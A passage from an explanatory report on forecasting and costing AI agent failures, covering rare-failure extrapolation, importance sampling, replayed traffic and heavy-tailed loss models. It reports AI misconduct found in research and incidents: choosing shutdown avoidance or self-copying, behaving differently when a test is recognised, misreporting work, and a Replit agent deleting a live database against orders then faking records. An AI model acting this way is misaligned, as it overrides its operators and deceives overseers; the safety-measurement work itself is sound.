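The argument for wider reporting is that outsiders can't correct a count they never receive. Even an incomplete official list would be useful, because researchers could match it against audits or insurance claims, as Gjertsen and colleagues did with Norwegian deaths. Minor incidents may also reveal a faulty tool before it causes a major loss. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, 90% said a method for tracking incident trends was needed.

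The objection is that most of the reports would be trivial and somebody would have to write and read them. If each of the invented fleet's 1,000 incidents took an hour to report and an hour to assess, the work would occupy about 12 people full time, nearly all of it on losses of $20. A regulator receiving such reports from hundreds of companies could easily overlook the few that mattered. A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee complete records, as the Norwegian deaths show.

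Reporting rules can also discourage people from looking. In Pakistan, superiors judge the police partly by crash numbers, and the highway study suggests this is one reason officers are reluctant to record non-fatal injuries. An AI company judged by its incident count could similarly improve its figures by weakening its monitor.

The objection is strongest against individual reports of minor incidents. Providers could instead publish monthly totals for each severity band, along with the number of sessions, and write full reports only for larger losses. The invented fleet's 999 small incidents would then fill one row of a table. Providers would also need to state how many sessions they had searched and what a random audit had found. Otherwise, a company with a better monitor could look more dangerous than its competitors just because it detected more incidents.

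## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Logs, databases and surveys count incidents that have already happened, so before a release a developer has only tests, which cover far fewer inputs than the agent will later receive. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 333, which would still allow 30,000 failures a month in the invented fleet.

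Larger tests soon become too expensive. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time, but on 1,000 questions the first would make about one mistake and the second probably none.

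### Elicitation probabilities

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe response on one run and a harmful one on the next. A test that runs each input once records only a pass or a fail. Running an input many times estimates its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the input makes the model produce a given behaviour. Two inputs that both passed may have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and the first is a much stronger warning.

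Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

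### Extending a line through the ten worst inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw test inputs at random from the same population as the real inputs, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *x* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher *p* gives a higher score.
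3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, marks roughly the 1-in-1,000 input.
4. Let *S* be the share of inputs that score above *x*, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *ax* + *b*, to the ten points. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to rarer inputs and convert the scores back to probabilities.

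Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, log *S* is nearly straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting the Gumbel type here, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

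To get a forecast from the line, let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one input in *n* exceeds. Then *S* = 1/*n* at that score, and log *S* = −log *n*, so

−log *n* = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

Jones and colleagues print the equation with log *n* − *b* instead, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above. The last step converts the score back to *p*, using *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)). Under these formulas, −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion every time *n* grows tenfold.

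Suppose a test on the invented fleet's agent finds that the 1-in-100 input has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the 1-in-1,000 input has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −log *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast repeats that fall at each further step:

| Input | −log *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
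| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With the sign as printed, the last figure would be 99.7%.

Jones and colleagues turn the line into three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs. For a million inputs in the invented example, it is about 6.5%.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, it is about 1 in 2.4 billion.
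- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the *n* inputs once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). For a million inputs, it is about 74%.

The aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk because the small probabilities of thousands of inputs add up. The average elicitation probability in this example is about 1.3 in a million. If each of the invented fleet's sessions were one such input, the fleet would have about 13 such failures a month. A test that ran 1,000 inputs once each would have about a 1 in 750 chance of producing any.

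The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. The forecast for the 1-in-a-million input would drop from 6.5% to 2.6% if the true probability for the 1-in-1,000 input were half the measured value, and rise to 14% if it were double.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each topic, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with results on larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which can be calculated from a model's token probabilities without repeated sampling.

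The second set of tests is closer to what agents do. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and used them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 two-choice questions. One choice in each question was a misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked that action.

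For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
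| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better on every measure, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests of 1,000 requests were more accurate, with average errors between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

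The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time for dangerous information, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. For misaligned choices, they were too low 24% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for the log-normal model.

The small errors for worst-query risk in the misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because the model has only two options. The highest probability among thousands of prompts is then often large, which leaves little room for an error of several orders of magnitude. In the harder cases, where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.19. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they may behave differently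 when taking actions with real tools.

These tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, because the researchers needed to know the true answer to check their forecasts. Going from 1,000 test inputs to the invented fleet's 10 million sessions would require extrapolating by four orders of magnitude.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The method needs good estimates of *p* for the worst test inputs, which can require a great many responses. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 responses will contain one failure on average. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed with importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They alter the model so that it fails more often, sample responses from it, and correct the estimate for the change.

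To alter a model, they weaken a pattern in its internal activity that is associated with refusing requests. They then bring the altered version partway back towards the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few words. Each harmful response counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the response in the original model / probability in the altered model

The estimate of *p* is the sum of the weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and its altered version gives it once in 10. In 500 samples from the altered version, about 50 are harmful and each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

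On the 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions. But 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to verify probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and some of the estimates were below 1 in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

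Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but one rewording raised the chance to 28%. A test with only one version of each request could therefore miss most of the danger. The researchers also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests.

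Importance sampling can fail when the altered model misbehaves differently from the original. If the altered model rarely produces the original's typical failure, most estimates will be too low, and a few will be far too high. The related method in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post, has a similar weakness. It blends a model with an unsafe one and extrapolates from blends in which failures are common. A commenter imagined an unsafe model that calls people "numbskull" when the original would say "buffoon". The trend across the blends would then reflect how often they say "numbskull", and the method would underestimate how often the original insults people.

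Other researchers break a rare failure into more likely steps. If one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, five levels are enough to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only a model's responses. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead monitor partly written responses and devote more of their sampling to continuing those that seem headed for a failure.

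### Whole agent sessions

Forecasting rare failures is harder for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's session is much longer than a chatbot's answer. In importance sampling, each token has a ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. The weight of an output is the product of these ratios. If the altered model makes each token 1% less likely than the original does, a 1,000-token output gets a weight of about 23,000, and a few such outputs can dominate the estimate.

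In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this by training the altered model to produce the rare event more often while keeping the weights stable. They tested over 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even including training. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were features of text, such as whether particular tokens appeared, rather than agent actions, such as changes to a database.

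Repeated sampling also requires the agent to start from the same situation each time. If a session has 40 tool calls, repeating it 10,000 times makes 400,000 calls, and the developer can't let the agent send the same email to a customer thousands of times. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a partial solution from OpenAI, in which a second model simulates the tools' responses. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 records of coding agents used inside the company. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It chose wrongly in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator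 had none of these resources.

Sessions aren't independent of one another either, and the formula for aggregate risk doesn't account for this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions for cases where agents misread instructions, overstepped them or misreported their work. When a session had one of these problems, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the first had none. Difficult projects may explain much of the gap.

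### When test inputs differ from real ones

The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same population. Even when that is true, a small test can miss a rare and dangerous kind of input. Suppose that in 1 of every 100,000 sessions in the invented fleet, the agent opens a web page with hidden malicious instructions and then fails half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these pages. The line through the top ten scores would still forecast 13 failures a month, but the pages would cause another 50 failures.

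Schwarzer and Niekum found this kind of underestimate for all eleven models they tested. They used messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real messages to ChatGPT, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among another 2,050.

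Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make forecasts too high. A tail that curves away from the straight line can make them too high or too low. A dangerous kind of input that is missing from the test makes them too low, and fitting the line more carefully cannot correct this. In a game where users try to extract a password from a model, the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the later prompts from the other types. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

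As a remedy, they propose training the model until forecasts from small samples prove accurate on large ones. In the password game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. The error fell 14-fold for a simple agent that crosses a grid with occasional traps, where the forecast covered whole episodes rather than single responses. The training must include samples of the dangerous inputs, though, so it can't prepare a model for a danger that nobody has thought of.

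### Tests built from real traffic

A developer can reuse real inputs instead of inventing test ones. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last response, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) tests this method on about 1.3 million conversations from successive GPT-5 models, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the most recent one, GPT-5.4. The predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases.

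The approach was most useful when a new model behaved differently from the old one. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half and OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts for it. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

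The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Changes in what users asked would have made the forecast for any kind of misbehaviour wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. That is reassuring about gradual changes in use, but not about a new model with new tools, which people may use for work that doesn't appear in past conversations.

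Outsiders can do something similar with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They did not test whether public data would work as well for agents.

Tests built from real traffic are also harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional test, 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every score in the test will be too low, and adding more inputs of the same kind won't help. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but a forecast is easier to trust when the model can't distinguish the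 test from real use.

Replaying traffic, like any other test, can miss failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An analyst could combine the two approaches by drawing inputs from real traffic, estimating their elicitation probabilities and extrapolating from those estimates. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling.

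### Adversaries and gradual releases

Attackers violate the assumption of a stable population more than ordinary users do, because they deliberately look for the worst input. In the invented example, the 1-in-a-million input has a 6.5% chance of causing a failure. An ordinary user might never send it, but an attacker who found it could send it ten times, with about an even chance of causing at least one failure, and then share it with others.

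Wang and colleagues explicitly include the share of attackers in the forecast. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the invented fleet's sessions comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time, while ordinary sessions fail once in 10 million. Attackers would cause about 100 failures a month and everyone else about one, so the forecast would depend almost entirely on the attackers' share of sessions and their success rate, both of which the developer has to guess. In tests on attempts to get round a model's safety rules, Wang and colleagues' estimates were within 2.6% of reference values on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Those tests also fixed the mix of attackers in advance, whereas real attackers change their methods when one stops working.

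Red-teamers search directly for inputs that cause failures. This is better suited to finding out what a determined attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show how often failures will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

They suggest continuing to forecast after release, updating the line as real inputs arrive. A developer could first release the invented fleet's agent to 1% of sessions, providing 100,000 real inputs in a month. Forecasting for the full 10 million would then require extrapolating by two orders of magnitude instead of four. The limited release would also have a 63% chance of including at least one of the malicious web pages, compared with 1% in the original test.

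The developer would still have to find that session among the 100,000 and estimate its elicitation probability by replaying it with simulated tools. The first users may also differ from later ones, and attackers may wait until more people depend on the agent. A gradual release is a poor way to learn about a failure that would be unacceptable even once, because the first evidence could be the failure itself.

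## Estimating how bad the worst incidents could be

A forecast of how often an agent will fail does not estimate how much the failures will cost. In the invented fleet's month, 999 incidents cost $20 each and one cost $500,000. An operator who missed the expensive incident would calculate an average loss of $20, with a margin of error of zero because every recorded loss was the same, and recording thousands more $20 losses would not correct the average.

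Real losses come in every size, so suppose the invented fleet's losses do too, and that 1% of its incidents cost more than $10,000. With 12,000 incidents a year, 120 would exceed that amount. To estimate the worst of them, an analyst needs to know how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

### Log-normal and Pareto tails

Losses are log-normal if their logarithms follow a bell curve. This tends to happen when a loss is the product of many factors, such as the number of files an agent reached and the share of them it damaged. In a Pareto-type distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds a large amount *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If α is 1, losses above $1 million are a tenth as common as losses above $100,000, and the same ratio holds at every tenfold step after that. With log-normal losses, that ratio shrinks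 with each step.

Here are two possibilities for the invented fleet that agree on losses above $10,000 and above $100,000:

| Loss above | Pareto-type, α = 1 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 120 a year | 120 a year |
| $100,000 | 12 a year | 12 a year |
| $1 million | 1.2 a year | 0.7 a year |
| $10 million | Once in 8 years | Once in 43 years |
| $100 million | Once in 83 years | Once in 2,300 years |

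A year or two of records could not show which column was right, although the columns differ 27-fold at $100 million.

The two distributions also differ in whether they have a finite mean. In the log-normal case, the average incident costs about $850. In the Pareto case, incidents that cost between $10,000 and $100,000 add about $230 to the average, as do those between $100,000 and $1 million and every further tenfold range. The sum grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, but a Pareto-type distribution has a finite mean only if α is above 1 and a finite variance only if α is above 2.

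Real losses are finite, so an infinite mean is a feature of the model. In practice, it means that the average recorded loss keeps rising as more incidents are recorded, because the new incidents include ever larger losses. When α is 0.5, doubling the number of incidents roughly quadruples the total loss. When α is between 1 and 2, the average settles, but slowly, and the usual margin of error is unreliable because its formula assumes a finite variance.

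### Peaks over threshold

An analyst who wants to know about the worst losses doesn't have to describe the $20 ones. The peaks-over-threshold method uses only the losses above a high threshold *u*, and works with their excesses, meaning the amounts by which they exceed it. The method rests on a theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the forecasts of rare failures. As *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

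chance that an excess is above *y* = (1 + *ξy*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *β* sets the size of ordinary excesses. The shape *ξ* determines how heavy the tail is:

- If *ξ* is positive, the tail is Pareto-type with α = 1/*ξ*. The mean is finite only if *ξ* is below 1, and the variance only if *ξ* is below 0.5.
- If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*β*) and the tail is light. Log-normal losses belong here in theory, but they approach this form so slowly that at realistic thresholds they often look as if *ξ* were positive.
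- If *ξ* is negative, losses have a maximum, at *u* − *β*/*ξ*.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the threshold. If it is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that the theorem doesn't cover. If it is too high, too few remain. Analysts usually try many thresholds and take the lowest one above which the estimated shape stops changing.
2. Fit *β* and *ξ* to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable.
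3. Check the fit by plotting the observed excesses against those that the fitted distribution predicts. The largest few need particular attention, because a formal test can pass even when they lie far from the line.
4. Report a range as well as a best estimate. With *n* excesses, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n*, and the 95% range extends about two standard errors either way.

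If λ losses a year exceed the threshold, the amount that a loss will exceed once in *T* years on average is

*u* + (*β*/*ξ*) × ((λ*T*)^*ξ* − 1)

### The invented fleet's worst loss in ten years

For the invented fleet, *u* is $10,000 and λ is 120. Suppose the scale is $20,000. Ten years bring 1,200 large losses, so if the shape is 0.2, the once-in-ten-years loss is

$10,000 + $100,000 × (1,200^0.2 − 1) ≈ $323,000

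If the shape is 0.8, it is

$10,000 + $25,000 × (1,200^0.8 − 1) ≈ $7.25 million

The typical large loss is nearly the same in both cases:

| | Shape 0.2 | Shape 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Median large loss | $25,000 | $29,000 |
| Average large loss | $35,000 | $110,000 |
| Once-a-year loss | $171,000 | $1.14 million |
| Once-in-ten-years loss | $323,000 | $7.25 million |
| Once-in-a-century loss | $564,000 | $45.8 million |
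| Share of large-loss costs from losses above the once-in-ten-years level | 1% | 27% |

The last row shows why even a long record of losses can be misleading. With a shape of 0.8, losses above $7.25 million account for more than a quarter of the long-run cost of large losses, yet any given decade has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

Now suppose the operator has recorded 36 large losses, which takes less than four months, and estimates the shape at 0.5. The standard error is 1.5/6, or 0.25, so the 95% range runs from about 0 to 1. Both 0.2 and 0.8 are well inside it. If the scale stays at $20,000, the once-in-ten-years loss could be anything from about $150,000 to $24 million. (The range narrows somewhat if the analyst allows for the fact that a higher estimated shape usually comes with a lower estimated scale.)

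After a full year and 120 large losses, the range for the shape would be about 0.23 to 0.77, and the once-in-ten-years loss could still be anywhere from about $370,000 to $6.1 million. Estimating the shape to within 0.1 would take about 860 large losses, or seven years of records, and the operator would probably have replaced the agent several times by then. These calculations also assume that losses are independent. If one faulty update caused 30 of the 36 losses, the operator has learned much less than it would have from 36 independent ones.

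### Evidence from cyber losses

Nobody has published monetary figures for enough agent losses to fit such a model. The closest case where these models have been tested is cyber incidents, which also involve leaked data and broken systems, and which victims also prefer not to disclose.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 American data breaches from 2005 to 2015, measuring each by the number of records exposed. They tried more than 20 distributions, and their statistical test rejected all but the log-normal. The median negligent breach exposed 383 records, the median malicious breach exposed 3,141, and the largest breach exposed 130 million. They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade.

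Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, reached the more alarming conclusion that the distribution of breach sizes had a very heavy tail that was getting heavier. They merged two databases and studied the 619 breaches since 2007 that exposed more than 50,000 records. The tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. With an index below 1, the average breach size would be infinite unless breach sizes had an upper limit.

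The studies disagree partly because they looked at different losses. Edwards and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole range of breaches, most of which were small, so their good fit is weak evidence about the worst breach. Their largest breaches strayed from the log-normal line, and they acknowledge that the tail of their distribution is indistinguishable from a Pareto-type tail found in earlier research. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) used a later, larger version of the same database (9,015 breaches) and found that a generalized Pareto distribution fitted better than a log-normal one.

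Estimating financial losses also requires converting records into dollars, and Edwards and colleagues compared two ways to do this. A flat rate of $201 per record gives a cost of $16 billion for a breach of 80 million records. A formula in which cost grows more slowly than the number of records gives about $2 billion. Under the second formula, a breach of ten times as many records costs less than six times as much, so costs have a lighter tail than record counts. Wheatley and colleagues' tail indices of 0.57 and 0.37 for records would become about 0.75 and 0.49 for costs, still too low for a finite mean.

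Other studies used data on actual costs. *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015) identified 994 cyber incidents in a database of 22,075 operational losses and found that the cyber losses were generally smaller than the others. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used the peaks-over-threshold method to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks".

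This two-part approach suits agents because an operator has plenty of data on small losses and little on large ones. If incidents below $10,000 in the invented fleet cost $50 on average, the average over all incidents is about $400 with a shape of 0.2 and $1,150 with a shape of 0.8. The operator can measure the $50 average precisely, but the 1% of incidents above $10,000 account for 88% of the total cost with a shape of 0.2 and 96% with a shape of 0.8.

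*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) gives newer estimates from two databases of financial losses, Advisen and SAS. Its negligent category, which covers system errors and accidental disclosures, is the closest to an agent's mistakes.

| Database and category | Losses in the tail | Tail index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
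| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether the mean is finite. With the two negligent estimates of the tail index, 1.15 and 0.64, the invented fleet's once-in-ten-years loss would be about $11 million and about $830 million, respectively. The larger loss is hard to believe of agents that mostly fix code and move meetings. An analyst shouldn't copy either figure, but the cyber evidence does make a light tail a poor default.

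The databases may make the tail look heavier than it is. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German…* criticises earlier models, including those of Edwards, Wheatley, Eling and their colleagues, for relying on public databases that are especially incomplete for smaller firms and smaller events. If a loss ten times as large is 1.8 times as likely to enter the database, a true tail index of 1.25 will look like 1, and a finite mean will look infinite. Eling and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing incidents before and after American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They found no strong evidence of it, though the test covered only personal data in the United States. Missing data also limit the sample. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) could use only 3,792 of its 132,126 events, because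 the rest lacked a loss figure or details of the company.

Researchers also disagree about whether cyber losses are getting worse. Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents had multiplied over two decades but that their severity had not changed significantly. Malavasi and colleagues found that both the mean and the median loss rose between 2008 and 2020. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) puts extreme losses at $2.5 billion, more than four times their size in 2017. The average direct loss is about $500,000, according to an IMF figure reported in Mexico Business News' *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector*.

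Even among the largest cyber losses, a few account for much of the total cost. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of these losses from 2015 to 2019, which cost $18 billion in total. The median was $47 million and the average about $175 million. Five exceeded $1 billion, and a single malware campaign, NotPetya, caused nearly a fifth of the total. Even estimates of the typical cost vary by source. For ransomware, mnemonic's *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude* quotes two 2025 reports, one with a median payment of $115,000 and the other $1 million.

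### Whether the worst AI losses are growing

Trout and colleagues found that AI incidents had grown more slowly than usage, but they also claimed in July 2026 that the largest loss from a single incident appears to be rising. Both could be true, and fewer incidents per session would not necessarily mean a lower cost per session. If incidents per session fell by 80% and the average incident became five times as costly, the cost per session would stay the same.

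Trout and colleagues rely mainly on individual cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. AI companies also face a growing number of wrongful-death suits, and Trout and colleagues suggest that each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

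A handful of chosen cases can't establish a trend. Only the Air Canada case has a known outcome, and the larger amounts are allegations or guesses about future settlements. The harm in all of them also came from what a chatbot or search engine wrote, whereas an agent can do damage by acting. Trout and colleagues list agent failures, including a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. But they don't estimate the cost of that damage.

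They also point out that reliability has improved more slowly than capability, and that Anthropic's Mythos models have found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is a good reason to expect larger losses in future, but it isn't evidence that losses have already grown.

Growth in use would by itself push up the largest recorded loss, even if the distribution of losses never changed. If incidents double every year, the latest year contains about half of all incidents so far, so it has about a 50% chance of containing the largest loss. Trout and colleagues' incident index roughly doubled each year. If the true number of incidents grew as fast as usage, about 4.5-fold a year, the chance would be 78%.

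The new record can also be much larger than the old one. If the invented fleet grew tenfold with the same incident rate, its once-in-ten-years loss would become its once-a-year loss. With a shape parameter of 0.8, the once-a-year loss would rise from $1.14 million to $7.25 million, even though each incident would be no more likely to be severe. Totals can also jump without any growth. When Edwards and colleagues simulated data breaches with no trend in size or frequency, the number of records exposed rose by 282% from one year to the next in 17.6% of cases.

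A fairer test would compare the share of incidents above a fixed cost in each year. If 1% of the invented fleet's incidents cost more than $10,000 one year and 2% did the next, growth in use could not explain the change, though better reporting of large losses might. An analyst could also draw equal-sized random samples from both years and compare their largest losses. Both tests require the cost of each incident, but the series in Trout and colleagues' index contain only counts, so their claim about severity is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

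### Caps on a loss

Every real loss has a limit. An agent can't send more money than the account holds, or delete more records than it can reach. The loss is also limited by how fast the agent acts and how long it runs before somebody stops it. Suppose a shop's agent can approve at most 60 refunds an hour, each for up to $200, and works for no more than ten hours before a person checks. The most it can give away in that time is $120,000.

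An insurance policy has a maximum payout, and a software supplier's contract may limit its liability to the fees it received. These caps limit what the insurer or supplier pays, but the total harm is the same because someone else bears the rest. Eling and colleagues note that insurers mostly offer cyber cover of less than $1 million. An operator with $1 million of cover and a $7.25 million loss would still have to pay $6.25 million itself.

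Caps matter most when the tail is heavy. Suppose the invented fleet has a cap on each loss, so that any larger loss stops at the cap. The average large loss then depends on the cap and the shape:

| Shape | $1 million cap | $10 million cap | $1 billion cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.8 | $70,000 | $88,000 | $103,000 | $110,000 |
| 1.11 (tail index 0.90) | $99,000 | $169,000 | $367,000 | Infinite |

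With a shape of 1.11, an analyst who can't justify the cap can't justify the average either.

Past losses are a poor guide to the largest possible loss. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the largest possible data breach was about 200 million records and would grow by half over five years. Yahoo had already suffered a breach of nearly 3 billion accounts in 2013, but its full size became public only in 2017. Wheatley and colleagues had warned that their limit might not hold, since Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users. Underestimating the maximum also makes the estimated average too low. In the simplest version of their model, with a maximum of 152 million records, the average large breach exposes 3.1 million. If the maximum is 3 billion and nothing else changes, the average rises to about 15 million.

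A better way to find a cap is to examine what the agent can reach and what would stop it. A spending limit is a reliable cap if the bank enforces it, but not if it is only an instruction that the agent may ignore.

### When agents get wider access

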